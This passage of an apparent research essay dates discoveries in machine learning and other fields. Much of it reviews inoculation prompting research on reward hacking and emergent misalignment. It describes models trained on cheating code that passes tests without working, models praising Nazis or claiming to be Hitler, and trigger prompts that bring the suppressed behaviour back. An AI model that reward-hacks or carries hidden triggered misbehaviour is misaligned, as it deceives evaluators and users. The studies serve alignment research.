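In the original study, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. Later comparisons are less favourable to DPO. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a review from January 2026, calls the evidence "nuanced" and cites a study in which PPO improved on DPO by 2.5%, while better preference data brought an 8% improvement. According to the review, training with PPO also costs four to eight times as much as training with DPO. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 judged answers to prompts from Anthropic's collection. PPO won 42% of the comparisons and DPO 30%, and the rest were ties.

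If PPO can give slightly better results, the largest laboratories probably lost little from the 44 months without DPO. The delay mattered more to groups that could not afford PPO or get it to work.

One weakness of DPO is that the answers in its training data often come from another model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a remedy called online DPO, in which the model being trained writes new answers at every step and a reward model picks the best and worst. Bringing back the reward model makes the method less simple, but online DPO is consistent with the 2019 findings of Ziegler's team, whose summaries improved with fresh comparisons.

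## Inoculation prompting: a fix for a problem framed months earlier

Researchers had wanted a simpler way to train on human preferences for years before DPO. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, is best known as a remedy for a problem first described in February 2025, eight months before the technique was named.

The technique deals with fine-tuning examples that teach a useful skill and a bad habit together. Suppose a set of programming exercises comes with sample answers that cheat. One exercise asks for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of any number, and its only test checks that the function returns 2 for 10. The sample answer always returns 2, so it passes the test but is useless. Researchers call this reward hacking, and a model trained on such answers learns to do it.

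The obvious remedy is to write better tests or pay for better answers, but this can be expensive. Inoculation prompting instead keeps the same answers and adds an instruction to each training exercise that explicitly requests the flaw, for example that the code "should only work on the provided test case". When people use the finished model without that instruction, it cheats less than a model trained on the same answers with ordinary requests.

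### Spanish in capital letters

Two teams introduced the technique in October 2025, in papers with the same main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, began with a harmless case. They trained models on answers to school maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters, and then asked about other subjects. When training included an instruction to speak Spanish, Qwen2.5-7B, a small public model, gave 75% of its later answers in English and in capitals. With an instruction to use capitals instead, 96% of later answers were in Spanish and in ordinary letters. The training data contained no examples of either combination.

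Their main application was emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues had reported in February 2025. Betley's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers that contained undisclosed security holes. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate of such answers as 20%, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled programming tasks.

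Tan's team put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example. This almost eliminated the broad misalignment that came from training on three datasets, which contained the insecure code, reward hacks, and odd but harmless tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The models still wrote insecure code, so the instruction had only stopped the bad behaviour from spreading. A similar instruction that mentioned code but no flaw did not help.

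In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) focused on whether models still learn the useful skill. Their baseline, called Pure Tuning, Safe Testing, trains the model with ordinary requests and warns it against the flaw only when people use it. On the coding exercises, all four of their inoculation instructions did better than this baseline. With two of the four, Qwen 2 wrote more correct programs than before training, even though every training answer was a cheat.

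They also found a way to choose the instruction in advance. They measured how strongly each candidate brought out the flaw before training, and compared this with how well it worked as an inoculation:

| Skill | Flaw in the examples | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving programming exercises | Cheating on the test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Always agreeing with the user | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
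| Scoring restaurant reviews | High scores whenever a review mentions ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Writing persuasive replies | Abusiveness | Qwen 2 7B | 0.69 |

Small changes in wording could still matter a lot. In the test on agreeing with the user, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

### Why asking for the flaw might help

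Training changes a model's weights most when its predictions are furthest from the examples. If a model gives a cheating answer a probability of 1%, the loss on that example is −log 0.01, or 4.6. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability to 50%, the loss is only 0.69, and training puts much less pressure on the model to cheat in general.

Tan's team tested this idea by teaching a model that "Alice" speaks German. The sentence "You are Alice" then inoculated the model against learning German from new examples, but it did not work without the earlier teaching. One of Wichers's results fits the idea less well, because the instructions worked as inoculations even though none of them got Qwen 2 to cheat on the exercises before training.

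Another possibility is that the model ties what it learns to the training prompt, regardless of the prompt's content. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* reports that fixed, arbitrary prompts can have this effect, and that rephrasing the instruction from example to example reduces it. This probably accounts for some but not most of the benefit, since both teams found that irrelevant instructions did much worse than ones describing the flaw.

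### From the laboratory to Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported using the technique in reinforcement learning, where learning to reward-hack had made its models more broadly misaligned. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting reduced that misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic said it had started using the technique to train Claude. Adoption was far quicker than for ReLU. Anthropic, a large developer, took up the technique within about a month, partly because some of Wichers's co-authors worked there or were on its fellowship programme.

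Later tests showed that the bad behaviour often remains after inoculation and that certain prompts can trigger it. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, which made the model claim to be Hitler in 31% of tests. When the team added the inoculation "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training, the model rarely made this claim in ordinary use, but it did so almost every time the same sentence was put back in the prompt. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger the claim.

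The leak was smaller under conditions closer to Anthropic's. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when the inoculation instruction was repeated after training on another model's answers, but 11.6% after training on its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the leak in a different model.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring the behaviour back most strongly when they produce activations close to the ones the inoculation produced. That might help developers search for triggers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested an alternative to inoculation prompting that prepares the model at an earlier stage of training. It reduced misalignment, but it did worse than inoculation prompting on questions close to the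 training data and about equally well on others.

### Six years, thirty-two months or eight

Before 2025, researchers had already trained models on text labeled with a description of itself. In September 2019, Nitish Keskar and colleagues published CTRL, a language model trained on text labeled by source or subject. Users typed a label to get that kind of text. In February 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues marked training passages as good or bad, then prompted the trained model for good ones.

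The oldest related method that Wichers and colleagues cite is hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method for training robots and other agents. If a robot pushes a puck to the wrong place, the method also records the attempt as a successful push to that place. Inoculation prompting similarly changes the request to fit a bad answer.

The lags in this table's second column end at a control experiment in the paper by Betley's team, which may have been the first demonstration of inoculation prompting.

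| Starting event | Date | Lag to October 2025 | Lag to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight experience replay | July 2017 | 99 months | 91 months |
| CTRL | September 2019 | 73 months | 65 months |
| Korbak and colleagues mark good and bad text | February 2023 | 32 months | 24 months |
| Mixtral Instruct | December 2023 | 22 months | 14 months |
| Betley and colleagues report emergent misalignment | February 2025 | 8 months | 0 months |

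Measuring the lag from CTRL or from Korbak's work assumes that inoculation prompting was a small step from there. Wichers and colleagues point out that the earlier methods need labels separating good examples from bad, while inoculation prompting needs only a description of the flaw. A larger difference is that Korbak's model trained on both kinds of text, so it had seen good examples. With inoculation prompting, every example can be bad, and the model has to behave well on a kind of request that was missing from its training. Nobody could have been confident from CTRL's results that it would.

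The technique also seems to need a model that understands the instruction, which is a reason to start the lag later than 2019. The oldest model in Wichers's experiments is Mixtral Instruct, whose weights became public in December 2023. The gains were slight, but Mixtral learned less cheating than it would have without the technique. Instruction-following models existed before Mixtral, and if the technique works on one from 2022, the enabled date moves back by a year or more.

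The eight-month lag has a different weakness because it starts from emergent misalignment, which is only one of the problems the technique solves. The four settings in Wichers's paper instead concern cheating, flattery, misleading cues and abuse. Researchers had been writing about most of these for years, and the paper cites a 2020 article on systems that meet the literal terms of a task but miss its purpose. For someone trying to stop a model from learning to reward-hack, the problem existed before the model did, so 22 months is a better estimate of the wait than eight.

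### The control that had already worked

To test whether the insecure code itself caused the broad misalignment, Betley's team made a second dataset with the same answers, but in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned. The team reasoned that a helpful assistant could have given those answers, so training on them did not suggest bad intentions.

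This is very close to inoculation prompting. The flaw stayed in the answers, the request openly asked for it, and the misalignment did not spread to prompts without the request. Wichers and colleagues write that Betley's paper had shown that the technique prevents emergent misalignment. Tan's team tested the resemblance further and found that models trained on the educational version still wrote insecure code about as often as the others, as inoculated models do. A prompt about teaching cybersecurity also brought back some of the misalignment.

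Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in GPT-4.1. It gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when prompts resembled the educational requests, and almost never with ordinary prompts. For GPT-4o, the figure with similar prompts was only 0.3%. This weakness does not disqualify the control as a demonstration, since what is now called inoculation prompting has it too.

The control was a better experiment than the later work in one respect. Its requests varied in wording and in the reason they gave, while the later work mostly used one fixed sentence. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* recommends varying the wording as a remedy.

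The case against counting it is that Betley's team was trying to explain an effect, not prevent it. They tested one kind of flaw, and no one could have concluded from that result alone that the same trick works for flattery or for Spanish, or that someone could write a single sentence and put it before thousands of examples.

But a demonstration can count as a discovery even if its author does not see its use. The control was public, systematic and successful, while the AI Dungeon transcripts of step-by-step prompting were not all three. If the technique is asking for the flaw during training to prevent emergent misalignment, it was discovered in February 2025, the same month as the problem, and took another eight months to be recognized. If the technique is the general method for any unwanted trait, it was discovered in October 2025, and the control was a strong hint.

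Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke co-wrote both the emergent misalignment paper and one of the October papers. Having helped produce the hint, they were among the people best placed to act on it. They already had the evidence, a model and computing power from the first study. They still had to see that a control could be used as a tool and test it on other problems. It is hard to tell how much of the eight months this took and how much went on running experiments and writing them up.

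### Whether the problem could have come sooner

If we count the lag from February 2025, we also assume that nobody could have noticed emergent misalignment earlier. If someone could have, the delay in asking the question may itself be part of the neglect, as it was with sex in bacteria.

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o to outside developers in August 2024, so outsiders using that model could have found the effect at most six months sooner. They might have found it earlier still with small public models. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues (2025) found severe misalignment in smaller open models after training on dangerous medical advice. Joseph Bejjani (2026) found the effect in a Llama model with only about a billion weights, and reduced it by inoculation.

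The choice of data matters, though. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared 13 models trained on insecure code and found almost no effect in the smallest, including one with 8 billion weights, and the largest effect in those above 200 billion. The paper also cites research in which bad medical advice produced misaligned answers about 42% of the time in a 32-billion-weight model and at most 9% of the time in an 8-billion-weight one. Someone who tried insecure code on a small model would probably have seen nothing and concluded that narrow training has narrow effects.

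Bejjani's model dates from September 2024, so a success on it moves the possible framing date back five months, no further than GPT-4o does. To justify an earlier date, someone would have to find the effect in a model from 2023 or earlier.

At least one earlier study came close to Betley's result. In October 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the user means no harm. Their models became more willing to comply with harmful requests, whereas Betley's expressed harmful views in reply to innocent questions, which is a stranger result. Asking a fine-tuned programming assistant about gender roles or its one wish takes a minute, but few people would have thought to do it, because only someone who suspects a connection has a reason to.

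### Two teams, partly independent

Wichers and colleagues first posted their paper on 6 October 2025, and the two groups released their work together. In a joint announcement, also titled *Inoculation prompting*, they explained that they had learned of each other's work too late to merge but early enough to coordinate the release and agree on a name, which Tan's group supplied. Because the groups coordinated, the close dates are not informative in the way that the coincidental timing of the two steering papers of 2023 was.

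The coordination explains why the papers came out in the same week, but not why two groups were working on the same idea in the same year. Others were also close. In a paper first posted in July 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards a bad trait during training so that the trait would be weaker afterwards. Tan's team credits them with finding that a prompt could in principle have the same effect. If that finding counts as a demonstration, the wait from February was five months.

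Inoculation prompting followed soon after emergent misalignment was known, and probably would have even without any one of these groups. This is some evidence that the step was easy for people already studying how fine-tuning generalises. The evidence is weaker than it would be from independent groups, because these groups read the same work and shared some members. For example, two of Wichers's co-authors also led a paper that month that applied a related method to reinforcement learning.

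The two October teams also seem to have started from different places. Tan's team set out to separate wanted traits from unwanted ones and used emergent misalignment as its main test. Wichers's team began with faulty tests and ratings. In the discussion under the announcement, one of its members recalled an original theory that did not involve malice. The theory was that a model never has to learn to disobey if its instructions match what training rewards. He had since come to doubt it, partly because asking the model to cheat did little harm even when the training answers were honest. If that team would have reached the technique without Betley's paper, February 2025 is the wrong start date for at least one of the two discoveries.

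## What the eight cases show about choosing a start date

This table compares the eight cases. The Fleming valve represents the 166 inventions, and a European ruling on hydrogen peroxide represents patent law. Two figures in a cell mean that the start date is disputed.

| Case and discovery date | From components | From a suitable model, material or instrument | From the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
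| Sex in bacteria, 1946 | 38 years (disputed) | 5 years, or 1 | 9 years, or 2 |
| Fleming valve, 1904 | 24 years, or 21 | 17 years | 5 to 7 years |
| Stable hydrogen peroxide, T 1077/92 | 100 years | Not dated | 100 years |
| Six AI milestones, average | 18 years (disputed) | Under 3 years (disputed) | Not dated |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, January 2022 | 35 months | 20 months (disputed) | At least 7 years, or 3 months |
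| Activation steering, May 2023 | 10 years, or 7 | 42 months, or 51 | 5 years, or 20 months |
| Direct preference optimization, May 2023 | 71 years, or 17 | 45 months | 44 months |
| Inoculation prompting, October 2025 | 73 months, or 32 | 22 months (disputed) | About 5 years, or 8 months |

If we use the first figure in each cell, counting from when the components existed gives the longest lag in six of the eight cases and ties for longest in the peroxide case. The difference is largest for direct preference optimization (DPO), where the lag is 71 years from that date, 19 times the 44 months counted from another start date. Chain-of-thought prompting is the exception because researchers were publishing on arithmetic word problems years before anyone put worked examples in a prompt.

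In four cases, the order of the dates depends on how the problem is stated. The problem steering addresses is older than GPT-2 if stated as controlling sentiment, but newer if stated as truthfulness. Sex in bacteria, chain-of-thought prompting and inoculation prompting have the same ambiguity.

Averaging a column would be misleading because the rows measure different things. The AI milestones were finished systems that made the news, so their lags include years of engineering. The peroxide lag ends with a patent application. DPO took some algebra and a few training runs, while the bacterial experiment also needed a strain that a random choice would have supplied one time in twenty. Two of the discovery dates are also disputable, because game players had posted step-by-step dialogues in 2020 and a control experiment had come very close to inoculation prompting eight months before the technique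 was named.

### Where each start date works and where it misleads

Counting from components works best when the parts were in separate fields and nothing else was missing. The information scientist Don Swanson found such a case in 1986. Papers on fish oil reported that it makes blood less viscous, and papers on Raynaud's disease, which cuts off circulation to the fingers, reported that patients' blood was too viscous. The two groups of researchers hardly cited each other. Swanson suggested treating the disease with fish oil, and a later trial gave the idea some support. Doctors could already have given patients fish oil, so nearly all of the lag was time in which nobody had connected the two findings.

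For most techniques, a lag counted from when the components existed also includes years when nobody could have shown that the technique worked. In 1948, the mathematician Claude Shannon described how to generate text from the probabilities of successive words, which is part of the idea behind language models. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* describes a hypothetical in which he trains a present-day model on the hardware of the mid-1940s. Training such a model takes around 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. ENIAC, which could do about 5,000 additions a second, would have needed more than 600 trillion years. The article concludes that the obstacle was inefficient hardware, not a lack of investment.

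Counting from when a suitable model became available measures how long people missed an experiment that would have worked. Activation steering, with a lag of 42 months, is the best example. But this start date depends on later knowledge, in this case that steering works on GPT-2, so the lag doesn't show that people had good reason to expect the experiment to work.

Counting from when a problem is recognized measures how quickly people respond to it. Surgeons, for example, had masks within a year of learning that talking spreads bacteria. But this start date leaves out the time people took to notice the problem. Zuckerman and Lederberg concluded that late solutions tend to come from two kinds of problem. Scientists pass over some problems in favor of others because they seem unimportant or unfeasible, as happened with Pauling and the structure of keratin. Other problems go unnoticed because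 of a shared belief or because they belong to no discipline. Besides bacterial sex, Zuckerman and Lederberg cite the physicist Steven Weinberg's view that his profession neglected quantum field theory in the 1930s because of prevailing attitudes to theory and evidence.

### Splitting a long lag into consecutive waits

Nobody has to choose just one of these dates. Putting them in order and subtracting each from the next gives a series of waits that add up to the longest lag. For sex in bacteria, the waits are:

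| Period | Wait | What happened at the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1908–1937 | 29 years | Sherman and Wing publicly looked for sex in bacteria |
| 1937–1941 | 4 years | Beadle and Tatum made mutants with nutritional defects |
| 1941–1944 | 3 years | Avery's group made the question seem important |
| 1944–1945 | 1 year | Lederberg worked out his plan, by July 1945 |
| 1945–1946 | 1 year | Lederberg and Tatum found recombination |

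The waits add up to 38 years, so someone who doubts the 1908 date can subtract the first wait and keep the rest. About three-quarters of the lag came before bacteriologists had clearly asked the question, and preparing and running the experiment took only the last year. Lederberg arrived at Yale in March 1946 and saw the first recombinants early in May.

A wait for a missing part may still include neglect. Sherman and Wing, for example, lacked a method that Browning had already published.

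The end of a lag can be divided in the same way. For chain-of-thought prompting, the 35 months from February 2019 consist of a 15-month wait for a model (GPT-3), 2 months until players posted their dialogues, and 18 months until Wei and colleagues tested the idea properly by measuring the effect.

### Counting researchers as well as years

An effort-adjusted lag multiplies the number of people working near a problem by how long they worked. Suppose 10 researchers work near a problem for three years, 200 work on it for a fourth year, and one of them then finds the solution:

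(10 × 3) + (200 × 1) = 230 researcher-years

The choice of start date matters much less when the lag is measured in effort than in calendar years. Moving the start to the end of the third year, perhaps because a better model came out then, shortens the calendar lag from four years to one, a cut of 75%. It reduces the effort only from 230 researcher-years to 200, a cut of 13%.

The two measures differ because fewer people are looking in a quiet year, so a discovery is less likely. Suppose each researcher-year has a 1% chance of success. Three years with a total of 30 researcher-years would have a 26% chance of producing the discovery (1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup>), while a fourth year with 200 people looking would have an 87% chance. It would be unsurprising if the first three years produced nothing, but a fourth year without a result would suggest that the problem was harder than it seemed.

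In The Roots of Progress, Crawford similarly compares invention to a gas, in which each molecule moves randomly but the whole follows predictable patterns. The total amount of research is like temperature, and the size of the market is like pressure in a particular direction. In an earlier essay there, he suggested that an economics student could fit such a model to data and identify the inventions that were measurably late.

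A field may have neglected a technique even if the effort-adjusted lag is small, because neglect would produce a long calendar lag with few researcher-years. Many researcher-years without success suggest that the discovery was difficult, unless everyone was repeating the same attempt, like the laboratories that all looked for bacterial sex in strain B.

The total effort also depends on who counts as working near the problem. For the 29 years before 1937, it is enormous if we count every bacteriologist, since all of them were in a position to ask the question, but almost zero if we count only those who were looking for bacterial sex.

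### Time zero in medicine

Medical researchers face the same choice when they measure how long patients survive. They can start counting from the diagnosis, the first day of treatment, or the day a trial assigned the patient to a group. They call this starting point the time origin, or time zero.

Suppose a man's cancer causes symptoms at 67 and kills him at 70. If doctors diagnose it from the symptoms, he survives for three years after diagnosis. If a screening test had found it at 63 and treatment had made no difference, he would have survived for seven years after diagnosis and still died at 70. In a group of such men, screening would raise the five-year survival rate from 0% to 100% without extending anyone's life, an effect called lead-time bias.

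Discovery lags can grow in the same way. Browning's paper, which Lederberg learned of only in 1950, added decades to the longest defensible lag, although the 1946 discovery itself had not changed. Historians who search more thoroughly for forerunners of a technique are likely to find a longer lag. But further research can also shorten a lag. Tabarrok notes on Marginal Revolution that some ideas turn out to have needed precursors and so were less late than they first appeared.

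A second error in survival studies is to include "immortal time", a period that patients had to survive to be in the group. For example, if researchers count transplant patients' survival from the day they joined the waiting list, they include a wait that everyone in the group survived, which makes transplants look better than they are. In a lag counted from components, the equivalent is any period in which no suitable model or material existed.

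Researchers reduce these errors by choosing the time origin before they see the results and using the same one for every group. Anyone comparing two fields should do the same, because measuring one field's lag from when the components became available and the other's from when the problem arose would make the first look slower even if both had worked at the same speed.

### Running the method on older models

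For recent techniques, researchers can test a claimed start date by running the method on older models. If the method works on a model, it was available by the time that model came out, as the tests on GPT-2 showed for steering and DPO. A failure is harder to interpret, because the tester may have chosen poor settings.

If a method works on a model from 2019 only after someone tries 500 combinations of settings, a researcher in 2019 who tried ten would probably have missed it. A fair test therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts and a minimum size for a visible improvement, both set in advance. The two tests already suggested, chain-of-thought prompting on T5 and the truthfulness method on GPT-J, are good candidates for this approach.

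### Discoveries made more than once

Older discoveries rarely allow such a test, but several people may have made them independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person made at about the same time, and concludes that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place. Kelly (2010) quotes its example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that it was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

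That example mentions only components. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that multiple discoveries suggest a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. This resembles counting from the latest of the three start dates, but adds the number of researchers as a condition.

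Independent discoveries often come close together. In a passage reprinted on (Roughly) Daily, Potter writes that Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent only a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office in 1876. Kelly gives examples from chemistry, including the liquefaction of oxygen and the electrolysis of aluminium, in which independent discoveries came within about a month of each other.

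Near-simultaneous publication by unconnected groups is evidence against a start date in the distant past. If a technique had a lag of 40 years, the chance that two such groups would publish it within a month of each other would be about 0.4% (1 − (479/480)<sup>2</sup>), by the same calculation as for the two steering papers of 2023. When this happens, something probably changed shortly before they published, perhaps a new part or a sudden growth in interest, but the coincidence alone does not show which. The argument also requires the groups to be independent, and the two inoculation teams were only partly so.

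A technique that only one person found is harder to use as evidence. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples, and that the ones made only once need special explanation. One explanation is that researchers stop looking for an answer once they have read it in a publication. Unpublished work doesn't stop others from looking. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death, and that others later made them again. An unpublished notebook can at least show that the means to make the discovery already existed.

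### Language models trained only on old text

A newer check is to train a language model only on text published before a chosen year, then test whether it can make a discovery that came later. If it can, the necessary ideas were probably in print by then. Repeating the test with later cutoffs could narrow down when the last necessary idea appeared. For example, *GPT-1905* has a sister model whose training text stops in 1900. The five extra years cover Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's electron theory, but not special relativity. If only the later model could work out special relativity, one of the ideas needed for it probably appeared during those five years.

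In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) proposed tests of this kind for a model with 13 billion weights, trained on English text from before 1931. Their candidates included Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. They also repeated a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind: could a model trained on text up to 1911 discover general relativity? They did not report any rediscoveries.

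After seeing a few programs in Python, a language model whose training text ends about sixty years before Python appeared wrote a function to decode a simple cipher. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example.

A failure by such a model is therefore weak evidence of what people at the time could have found. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found that talkie answered 55.8% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 50.8% for GPT-2 XL and 77.4% for a small model from 2025. Part of the problem is the quality of the scanned text. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning raised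 this to about 70%.

A success can also mislead, because later facts get into the training text. Old books may have modern introductions or footnotes, and some documents carry the wrong date. Despite filtering, talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps and other modern additions from their own model's training text, which stops at 1913. When they trained the model to answer questions, they accepted only answers whose words all came from a source of the period or a short list of common words such as "the".

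They then measured how surprising descriptions of 2,344 historical events were to different models. For models trained on old text, events after their cutoffs were more surprising, while for a modern model, surprise changed little over time. This is good evidence that the cutoffs mostly work, but a rediscovery test needs a higher standard because a single footnote explaining an invention could give away the answer.

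Telling a modern model to ignore what it learned after a certain date would be much cheaper. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells a model its memory ends on 31 December of a chosen year. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), prompts like this do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question. Potter's dates should therefore be treated with caution, because the model he used was probably trained on text about most or all of the 166 inventions.

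Models trained on old text could also help date recent techniques. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, which researchers built mainly to test financial forecasts. Someone could ask a model with a 2019 cutoff for ways to control a language model without retraining it. But the largest of these models have only 4 billion weights, so they may be too weak to produce anything useful.

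All these tests concern ideas, and a good idea may need materials that do not exist yet. A correct description of a transistor drawn from 1920s text would not show that anyone in the 1920s could have made one.

A related method could test when people might have framed a problem. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) proposes giving a system the literature up to a past date, asking it for research questions, and checking which of them scientists later pursued. The questions are then judged by what the field did rather than by someone's opinion. But this method would give low scores to the questions that matter most for measuring neglect. A system that asked in 1910 whether bacteria have sex would have got no credit for decades, because hardly anyone took up the question.

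### How to report a discovery lag

A reader can check a claimed lag if the person making the claim reports the following, shown here for activation steering:

1. The exact technique and its first public demonstration. Here it is steering text with a vector calculated by subtraction alone, which Turner and colleagues demonstrated in May 2023.
2. All three start dates, with the event behind each. The smile vectors of about 2016 supplied the last main idea, researchers were trying to control the sentiment of text by 2018, and the full GPT-2 became public in November 2019.
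3. The waits between those dates. They are about 2 years, 1½ years and 3½ years, for a total of about 7.
4. The number of people who could have tried, or a statement that nobody has counted them. No count is available here, but interest in how models work grew towards the end of the period, so the lag is probably shorter in researcher-years than in calendar years.
5. The result of any checks. The method worked on GPT-2 XL and perhaps on the smallest GPT-2, which would add nine months to the last wait. A second group published a similar method in June 2023, which suggests that the discovery had recently become more likely.
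6. The claim that the evidence supports. Outsiders could have shown that steering by subtraction works at any time in the 42 months before May 2023, and two groups came close with more complicated methods.
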